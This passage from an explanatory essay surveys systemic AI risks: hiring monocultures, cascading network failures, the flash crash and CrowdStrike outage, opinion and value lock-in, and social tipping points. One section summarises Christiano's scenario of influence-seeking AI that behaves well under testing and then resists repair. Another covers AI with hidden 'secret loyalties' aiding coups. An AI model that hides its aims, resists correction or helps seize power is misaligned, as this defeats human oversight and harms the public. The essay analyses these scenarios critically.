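If both firms use the algorithm and it misses the candidate, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake. Yet neither firm gains by going back to its recruiter. When its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires her 35% of the time with the algorithm and 32.5% of the time with its recruiter. The algorithm's advantage is larger when the rival uses a recruiter.

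*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the loss has a limit. In a more general version of this model, firms that each choose what is best for themselves still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, if each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes systematically biased, and disappears if the bias is unlimited.

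*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It covers 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics, using applicants' results on a set of online games. The company's models recommended rejecting about 42% of applications. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all of them. The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all ten, although only 522 people had applied for that many.

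For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess, though the two studies covered different kinds of jobs. A likely reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each application, so one bad session could count against someone many times.

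When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each of them passed at least 52. But people would have to apply for about 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Kim and colleagues simulated what language models might do to such a market. They had 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. However, when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who got jobs were happier with them if all firms used the same model. The favoured applicants could choose among several offers, and the firms they turned down then hired others. A monoculture can therefore harm applicants who are excluded while benefiting those who are hired,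 and both effects can occur without a threshold.

### How a failure spreads from one network to another

In the failures described so far, the shared component caused each one directly. In a cascade, failure spreads because each failed part overloads or misleads others. The standard model, from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and each computer needs one particular station.

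A power station or computer works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. Suppose some power stations fail at random. Their computers lose power, which cuts other computers off from the main computer network. The stations that depended on those computers then fail too, which breaks up the power network further. The failures either stop spreading at some point or destroy both networks.

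The table shows how much keeps working when each node has four links on average within its own network, calculated from the model's equations.

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and breaks up only after losing 75% of its nodes. The coupled pair collapses suddenly at a threshold of about 39%, when nearly a third of the nodes are still working. It is hard to tell from the figures for smaller failures how close that threshold is.

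A few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, because most failures hit minor nodes. But when two networks depend on each other, hubs make them more vulnerable to random failures, since a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. An AI company that serves thousands of organisations is a hub, so its resilience depends partly on much smaller suppliers.

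The model leaves out almost everything engineers do to prevent cascades. Each node depends completely on a single partner, has no battery or other backup, and is never repaired. The 39% figure is therefore not an estimate for a real power grid, and a model without repairs cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later found that if enough nodes can work without the other network, the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

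### A crash that lasted minutes and an outage that lasted weeks

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. That September, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

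High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. These trades raised the volume. The first program used high volume as a sign of healthy demand, so it sold faster, creating a feedback loop that no one had planned.

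The futures exchange had a simple damping mechanism that stopped the fall by automatically pausing trading for five seconds. Prices began to rise soon afterwards. By then panic had spread to individual shares, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier values. The regulators' account may be incomplete, because in 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash.

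The outage of 19 July 2024 is a purer case of a shared component. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* describes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services, so a regulator who looked only at CrowdStrike's share of all computers would have missed the risk.

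CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The industry had largely recovered by the next day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024), though Delta Air Lines took several days longer. Foley (2024), in *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, expected full recovery to take weeks or even months.

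### Whether AI traders would all sell at once

Central banks worry that AI could combine the two problems, with fast programs that react to one another and also share a model. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis, making it worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms were already using AI. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the suppliers that firms named. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, but that figure is probably out of date because the survey predates the AI agents of 2026.

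In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their own information and follow other traders. They repeated classic laboratory experiments in which traders buy or sell one after another, each with a private hint about an asset's value and a view of earlier trades. The models relied on their own hints more than human traders had, which suggests that AI advice could make some bubbles less likely. But the researchers could also get the models to herd by telling them to maximise profit when following the crowd was profitable.

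The experiments do not test the central banks' main worry, because traders can act alike without copying anyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 traders each have a 70% chance of reading the news correctly. If they judge independently, most of them will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If they all use one model that is also right 70% of the time, all 100 will be wrong 30% of the time, and they can all sell together without herding. A better test would give many AI traders the same public news and measure how similar their orders are.

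### What would make such a failure permanent

In the flash crash and the CrowdStrike outage, people outside the failed system could repair it. The exchanges could cancel trades, and technicians had working computers and knew which file to delete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a failure, its spread, the breakdown of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need separate evidence. The measurements of shared errors are evidence only for the failure, and the network model helps explain its spread.

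Recovery becomes much harder if the repair requires the thing that has failed. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators keep some that can start without it. If AI ran the grid from data centres that the same grid powered, and no engineers could still run the grid by hand, a restart could take a long time. The outage would not necessarily be permanent, because people would still have manuals and copies of the software. The outcome would depend on whether they could finish the repair before shortages of water, food and medicine did worse damage.

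Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that an AI failure could be permanent. Developers train AI by reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well. Christiano thinks this could produce systems that seek influence, such as money, access or control, because influence is useful for many goals. These systems would behave well and pass their tests as long as good behaviour was the best way to gain influence. People would then hand them more and more work, until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together.

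At that point, the systems may have more to gain from the struggle for control after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong, and the disruption creates conditions that other systems never encountered in training. More of them then go wrong, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Unlike the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, influence-seeking systems would resist repair, which could make the failure permanent.

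Christiano also fears there may be little warning. If people are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to persuade them to rely less on AI. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about banks before a financial crisis.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Training has to produce systems with such aims without their developers noticing. The systems also have to recognise when society can no longer recover, and many have to stop cooperating at about the same time. That last condition is demanding because systems with different aims would be rivals, and some might gain more by helping people restore order. But they would not have to coordinate. As in a bank run, each system that stops cooperating could leave the others with less to gain from existing institutions, and so with more reason to stop, creating a feedback loop that could have a threshold.

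The tests of shared errors are weak evidence for or against these assumptions. Two models that give the same wrong answer to a mathematics question share a weakness, but this is not evidence that they share an aim or would resist correction. Part of Christiano's scenario is possible even if AI systems do not seek influence, since a shock could still push them into conditions they handle badly. But such systems would not oppose repairs, so the outcome would depend on backups and manual skills, as in any other outage.

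### One good system or several different ones

One well-made shared system may fail less often than many mediocre ones, and its maker can correct a flaw for everyone at once. Suppose ten services replaced their separate systems, which each fail on 1% of days, with a shared one that fails on 0.2%. The expected number of service failures would fall by 80%, but all ten services would fail together. On these invented figures, sharing is better unless losing all ten at once does more than five times as much damage as losing them on separate days. That may be true of hospitals or banks but is unlikely for music apps.

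Diversity protects best when the alternatives really differ. The faulty CrowdStrike update did not crash computers running macOS or Linux. Using AI models with different brand names may offer less protection. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied the risk that two models checking the same claim will both accept it when it is false. They tested 15 models, mainly using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

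With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

Their formula shows why. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept p² + ρ·p(1 − p) of those claims. With p at 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering p to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Buyers may therefore do better with two accurate models from one family than with two weaker ones from different families. The formula covers only mistakes, however, and models from the same company can still go offline together.

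Improving a model does not necessarily help the people whom every system fails. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) followed commercial systems for recognising speech, emotions in faces and the tone of a text from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, cases that all its competitors got wrong made up 27% of those it could have improved on, but on average only 10% of the improvement. The researchers also found that human judgement is not always more varied, since dermatologists' successes and failures on a set of skin images coincided more than those of AI models.

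The Pentagon's decision to use several AI suppliers protects it if one withdraws or goes offline, but less well against mistakes that all their models make. For those, it needs a check that does not depend on a language model, such as a measurement or a person who can do the work unaided. In the network model, collapse becomes gradual rather than sudden once enough nodes can work alone, so such a fallback may not need to cover everything.

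Organisations can also share a system but update it in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. It has since begun to release such updates in stages. But staged releases catch only flaws that show up soon after a change. They don't protect against weaknesses that have been in every copy for years, like those that AI models found in widely used cryptography in 2026.

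## How values and power could become locked in

A value, a rule or a distribution of power is locked in when it persists because the means of changing it are gone or too hard to use. AI could cause this without anyone intending it if models learn people's opinions and repeat them, and people mistake this repetition for independent support. A person or group could also deliberately use AI to enforce a rule or keep a regime in power.

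### Opinions that come back as evidence

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that rent control has failed in her city, and the next version of the model learns from her conversation and many like it. When she asks again, the chatbot agrees with her more firmly. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes more certain, although she has counted her own opinion twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could eventually lead a whole population to settle on a false belief.

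Their model has one AI and many people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone takes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. People also take the AI's estimate into account, and the AI combines the estimates of all its users. Nobody corrects for the double counting. The group fails to reach the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies borrowed confidence by the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If the product is below 1, borrowed confidence shrinks with each trip, and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so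 later measurements have little effect.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. Whether a chatbot with millions of users would meet it as easily depends on how the AI combines their views. If all users together count for as much as one person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and his co-authors acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

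The "false" belief may also be only slightly wrong. In an illustrative calculation using the model's equations, with 100 people, equal weights and a product of 1.1, evidence from the hundredth round counts less than 1% as much as evidence from the first. But the final error is typically about 2% of the error in a single measurement, because the early measurements of 100 people together already give a good estimate. The loop would do more harm if everyone started with the same mistake, since later evidence could not correct it.

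Just above the threshold at 1, the final error is close to zero and grows gradually as trust increases, so this is not a tipping point like the pasture's. There is also no hysteresis, because new evidence outweighs borrowed confidence again once trust falls enough to bring the product below 1. Recovery still takes time. If borrowed confidence grew by 10% per round trip for 100 round trips, reversing that growth would take about 90 more at a 10% decrease each time. But the model treats trust as fixed, so it leaves open whether people who have become certain would ever lower their trust.

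### What simulations and chat records show

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They used it to simulate 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that knew all their opinions. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions started far apart and ended up bunched near one extreme.

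The instructions made this outcome more likely by telling the simulated people that they had to take an unambiguous stance and that the authority was an expert. The simulation introduced no new evidence about the topics, so nothing could pull opinions back. Real people also differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI began hosting in April 2023. The study used a version with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and his co-authors extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured how closely related they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion.

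The researchers expected the diversity of users' concepts to fall over time. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. They also expected diversity to turn downward whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because new versions learn from more recent human data. On their main measure, it did so at all three switches. Among the heaviest users, all six measures showed effects in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

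A drop after a switch to a new version could have other causes. For example, the new version may be better at some tasks, so people ask it about different things. Qiu and his co-authors say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They also measured which subjects people brought up, not what people believed about them. Someone could ask only about abortion for a month without changing her mind about it.

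WildChat's users also make its data harder to interpret. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes the collection as probably the best public one, but notes that heavy users dominate it. In a later, larger version, nearly 95% of users had only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), and everyone knew that others might read what they wrote. A fall in diversity could therefore reflect a change in who used the site. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) makes this more plausible, since it finds that individual users' habits tend to persist.

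Better data may be hard to get, since a clean test needs people whose views AI has not already influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether such a baseline still exists. AI companies could run randomized trials on their own users, as Qiu and his co-authors recommend. For now, the WildChat results are weak evidence that opinions are hardening, but they are a reason to run those trials.

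### One shared view, a steady slant or rival camps

AI could also shift public opinion a long way without locking it in. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) models a social network in which people influence one another and an AI edits their posts before others read them. Each person gives some weight to their original opinion. In the simplest version of the model, opinions settle at a single equilibrium that depends on the AI's slant, and they move back if the AI stops editing.

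The shift in opinion is a serious harm even though it has no threshold. It can be much larger than the slant in any one post, because people who have moved a little then influence others. As an invented example, suppose everyone gives their original opinion a weight of 10%, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards its own position. Under the paper's formula for a network where influence is evenly balanced, average opinion shifts by 4.7 times the initial nudge. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the factor reached 8.9.

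The two models differ mainly in how repetition affects people. In the lock-in model, each repetition makes people more certain, until new evidence no longer affects them. In the model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people's original opinions always keep influencing them. An experiment that followed the same people for months could test which model is more accurate.

Both models assume that everyone uses the same AI. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if people use different ones. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. If each AI learns from its own users, the AIs could become more different, which would give people a stronger reason to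 choose by party.

To test the learning step, the researchers took pairs of identical models and trained one on artificial feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and the other on artificial feedback from a 90% Republican audience. The paired models gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. But the audiences were deliberately extreme. When the researchers retested two model families with gentler training, the paired models differed on less than 4% of questions.

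Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models. Small initial differences between the models grew only when users cared enough about a model matching their politics and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The human data were consistent with differences either growing or not growing. When differences did grow, models that started slightly to the left or right almost always stayed on that side, so a chance difference early on could have lasting effects.

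Training every model on feedback from all users nearly eliminated the divergence, reducing it in one test from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%. However, pooling feedback this way resembles the lock-in model, where one AI combines everyone's views and returns them to everyone. Pooling could therefore reduce the split into rival camps but reinforce the views users already hold, unless developers also give the models evidence that does not come from their users.

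### How AI could preserve a set of values

Deliberate lock-in might last much longer. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve and enforce almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They argue that this is feasible but mostly don't address how likely it is.

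The first step in locking in values is to record them in enough detail. A written constitution doesn't cover questions that its authors never considered. An AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders could judge new ones much as they would have, and anyone with a copy of the AI could consult it centuries later.

The second step is to keep the record intact. Computers can store several copies, compare them, and restore any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five. A fire or an earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the copies have to be far apart.

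The third step is to have AI systems that are loyal to those values enforce them. Human officials have goals of their own, and they retire or die. An AI could run the courts, police and army without these problems if its makers knew how to give it the intended goals. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that people could learn to do it with enough time, partly because a dominant government could test its systems slowly and ban competing ones.

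Even a loyal AI might change as it learned about the world. For difficult decisions, the government could therefore start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation and ask it to decide. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and then vote. A government that feared such change enough could also stop research in philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that its AI never faced a question it could not settle.

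The last step is to prevent anyone from overthrowing the government. This requires one institution, or an alliance, with overwhelming economic and military power. It could then build more loyal AI systems than any opponent and watch for attempts to build weapons or a rival state.

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and are less sure about loyalty. For the near future, the weakest part of the argument may be their assumption, which they mostly don't argue for, that somebody achieves overwhelming power. Copying data protects a set of values from accidents, but it doesn't give anyone military power.

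### From a temporary hold on power to a permanent one

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a government would not need all of this technology from the start. Leaders who can probably stay in power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever.

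Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If leaders face a 10% risk in every period, they have only a 35% chance of staying in power through ten periods, and they will almost certainly lose it eventually. Those ten periods would last more than 10,000 years, though, if each were twice as long as the one before. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, leaders have about an 81% chance of staying in power forever. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that leaders can hold power indefinitely only if each extension is considerably safer than the last.

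MacAskill expects AI to make it less likely that those in power, or their values, will be replaced. Leaders could live much longer or leave copies of themselves in charge, and they could choose the values of the AI systems that make up most of the next generation. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If people settle other star systems and these are easy to defend, whoever arrives first might keep them indefinitely.

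A group would have to seize power before it could lock it in. *Here Are The Pathways* discusses AI-enabled coups, in which a small group might use AI systems that are openly loyal to it or that have "secret loyalties", meaning hidden objectives that favour it. The paper recommends audits to find such objectives and notes that there has been little empirical work on the threat.

AI could make it easier for a leader to seize power by replacing people whose cooperation leaders have always needed. Suppose a leader needs 1,000 people to carry out an unlawful order, each has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and one refusal would stop it. The chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the leader needs only 100 people, the chance rises to 37%, and with 10 people it is 90%. Many small steps of automation can together make a sudden seizure of power much easier, even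 though no single step makes it possible.

A seizure of power can also be gradual. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders extend their own powers than because of classic coups. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that features of AI systems that help authoritarian rule, such as merged databases and too much reliance on automation, also occur in democracies and do not require advanced AI. A gradual seizure plausibly reinforces itself, because a leader who weakens the courts or the press can then extend their powers more easily.

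That feedback does not necessarily lead to permanent rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a concentration of power is not enough, and that one must also explain why the means of correcting it fail. AI can also create a new check on power, because a leader who automates the army becomes dependent on whoever supplies the AI, as the Pentagon was on Anthropic. Dividing control among several suppliers or agencies could strengthen this check, but only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

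### Why values might keep changing

History gives the strongest reason to doubt lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, the economist Robin Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but people keep altering it, and it stops working properly as its surroundings change. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would stay separate from everything else it learns. Even if they did, many immortal beings could compete without any of them taking over.

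MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that history could settle. Finnveden and his co-authors do more to explain why it might, by examining what ended past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A world government would have no other countries to defeat it, and one with loyal AI soldiers would face less risk of mutiny.

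Removing only one source of change may not make a regime last much longer. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. Even if Caplan is right, a regime would have to deal with foreign rivals and rebellion as well as succession to last indefinitely.

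Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be humanity's most important century. He listed lock-in among the weakest points of that argument in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail about whether lock-in is feasible, but how likely it is remains a matter of judgement.

A different objection to unintended lock-in is that AI companies often revise their models' published principles and can change a model's behaviour quickly. Tsirtsis and his co-authors found that X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok, supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to one of four guidelines, which asked for "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

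A slant in a model's instructions is not locked in if deleting a sentence removes it. But users cannot delete that sentence, and the company can add a new slant just as easily. Frequent revision protects well against a slant becoming entrenched by accident, but it does little to stop an owner who wants one. It also does little to undo changes the slant has already made to people's opinions. If those opinions enter the next model's training data, correcting the instructions will not remove them.

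### Lock-in that people want

Some things are worth making hard to change. People write rights into constitutions so that a temporary majority can't abolish them, and many would welcome a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution have kept some of their liberal values influential, in modified form, for over 250 years. He also argues for locking in some institutions now to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in later.

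Hanson thinks this remedy could cause lock-in, because a body strong enough to limit competition between nations and values would also be strong enough to impose its own values. MacAskill's preferred safeguard, a long period of reflection before humanity commits itself to anything, would need such a body to protect it.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people have approved, such as democratic votes. The US Constitution is hard to change but includes a procedure for amending it, and Americans have amended it 27 times. An AI that enforced a constitution would need equally clear instructions to accept amendments, and its makers would have to decide who could propose them.

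## How often societies really tip

The models of the pasture, the coupled networks and knowledge collapse all tip because their equations include a strong enough feedback, which real societies may lack. The clearest real cases of tipping are bank runs, riots and revolutions, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do.

### Runs, riots and revolutions

In a hypothetical example, 100 savers each deposit $1,000 in a bank, which keeps $20,000 in cash and lends out the other $80,000. If the bank must sell its loans quickly, it gets only half their value. When up to 20 savers want their money, the bank pays them in cash and every other deposit is safe. When 40 want it, the bank has to sell $40,000 of loans to raise another $20,000. That leaves $40,000 of loans for the 60 savers who waited, or about 67 cents for each dollar they deposited. A saver who expects more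 than 20 others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if every borrower will repay.

Whether a bank survives can depend on what its customers expect one another to do. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next. A closed bank doesn't reopen when its customers calm down, so the damage persists. Deposit insurance works because savers who know the government will repay them lose nothing by waiting, whatever other customers do. But most of the money in Silicon Valley Bank was above the insured limit.

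The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar chain reaction in 1978. In his example, each of 100 people in a crowd will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two others replaces the person who needs one, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical, since the average number of other rioters a person needs is 49.5 in the first and 49.51 in the second. But a reporter would probably describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful people with a single troublemaker.

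This example shows how much a small difference can matter, but it has no hysteresis. If the police remove the first rioter and people leave by the same rule, the person who needs 99 others now sees only 98 and goes home, then the next person does the same, until nobody is left. In contrast, a crowd of 90 people who each need 20 others will start rioting only if 20 troublemakers go first, but will continue after those 20 are removed, because each of the 90 still sees 89 others. Whether a chain reaction is also a tipping point therefore depends on how people's thresholds are distributed, which nobody can infer from the size of the riot.

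The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who hate a dangerous government pretend to support it, and each has a private threshold, the number of other protesters that would make joining worth the risk. Neither the government nor its opponents can see these thresholds. In Leipzig, protests against the East German government grew from small gatherings in September 1989 to about 70,000 people on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kuran's account fits this well, but it is hard to test because hidden thresholds could equally explain why a revolution never came.

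### Overturning a convention in the laboratory

Researchers can test for a threshold directly if they control how many people push for a change. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

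The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

This is good evidence of a threshold, though from only ten groups. The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the critical share for these groups was probably between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. In their model, the critical share depends on how many past rounds people consider, and people with short memories are easier to tip. The confederates stayed until the end, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would have survived without them. It probably would have, because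 by then the payments favoured it as strongly as they had favoured the old one.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeated the game with copies of a language model instead of people. The copies chose between two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Most saw a record of their last five rounds. The share of committed copies needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2%, a single copy out of 48, to 67%. In one model's population, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed copies.

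Much of this variation depended on which letter was the convention. Each model's population drifted towards one letter, even when single copies had no preference at the start, and a convention on that letter was much harder to overturn. The model that needed only 2% also had a shorter memory and a larger population than the others. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact shares probably don't apply to current ones. But the range suggests that a group of AI agents may not tip at the same point as a group of people.

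Critics suggested that the models might only be repeating what they had read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the groups developed preferences their individual members lacked. The spread of results also counts against this explanation, because a model that had memorised the human experiment would probably tip near 25%.

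### From names to norms

A naming game leaves out most of what keeps real norms stable. Neither name is better, switching takes no effort, and the only reason to use a name is that others do. Whether a video is genuine doesn't depend on how many people think it is, and courts and hospitals also depend on laws, budgets and skills that don't change when opinions do. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitments can make people more resistant to change, although in their model a bias towards the old convention raises the critical share only slightly.

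The closest parallel to AI may be fake accounts. Centola and colleagues mention people the Chinese government has reportedly paid to steer discussion on social media. To make up 25% of an online community with 1,000 genuine members, someone would have to add 334 accounts that never change their position. That used to require a large staff, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. The accounts might change the community's slang or its standards of politeness, but it doesn't follow that they could change what its members believe about vaccines.

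Outside the laboratory, estimates vary more. Ashery and colleagues cite proposals that a 30% to 40% share of women is needed to change conventions in corporate leadership, and cases in which 0.3% of a population was enough to start a change in language or behaviour. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2023), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed studies of how norms spread and found critical shares between 10% and 43%, with averages of 24% in models and 27% in empirical work.

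These averages are weaker evidence for a general threshold than they seem. In their numerical analysis, Everall and colleagues count a case as tipping if a minority norm becomes the majority norm. Because the averages cover only these successes, they don't show how often minorities of the same size fail. The analysis also defines the tipping point as the moment when adoption is accelerating most. That moment comes at 21% adoption on the ordinary S-shaped logistic curve, which describes the smooth spread of many new products and has no such threshold. The definition could therefore explain part of the agreement on about a quarter.

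### Looking for thresholds in thousands of experiments

Ecologists have much better data than social scientists, and even they have trouble finding thresholds. In 2020 a team of ecologists combined 36 meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of the same question, covering 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If thresholds were common and easy to see, the results at high pressure should split into two clusters, one for ecosystems that had tipped and one for those that hadn't. None of the 36 datasets showed this. Eight showed a weaker sign, a change in how widely the results spread as pressure rises, but the pattern fit a threshold in only three of them. Mostly, stronger pressure simply did more damage. The team concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to find thresholds that can serve as safe limits.

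The same team's simulations showed that its tests often miss real thresholds because moderate noise hides them. Other ecologists replied in 2021 that pooling data from many ecosystems hides them too. If 100 lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at different levels of runoff, the total number of murky lakes rises gradually. These ecologists also pointed to well-documented cases of individual ecosystems that tipped, and argued that managers can use a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. In experiments with fishing communities in Colombia, knowing that a threshold existed was enough for people to stay clear of it.

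Both sides can be right, because national figures for trust or skill combine thousands of newsrooms, hospitals and offices, some of which could tip without noticeably changing the total. But if they tip at different times, the country suffers gradual harm from AI, and workplaces that have not yet tipped can learn from those that have.

### Which social changes deserve the name

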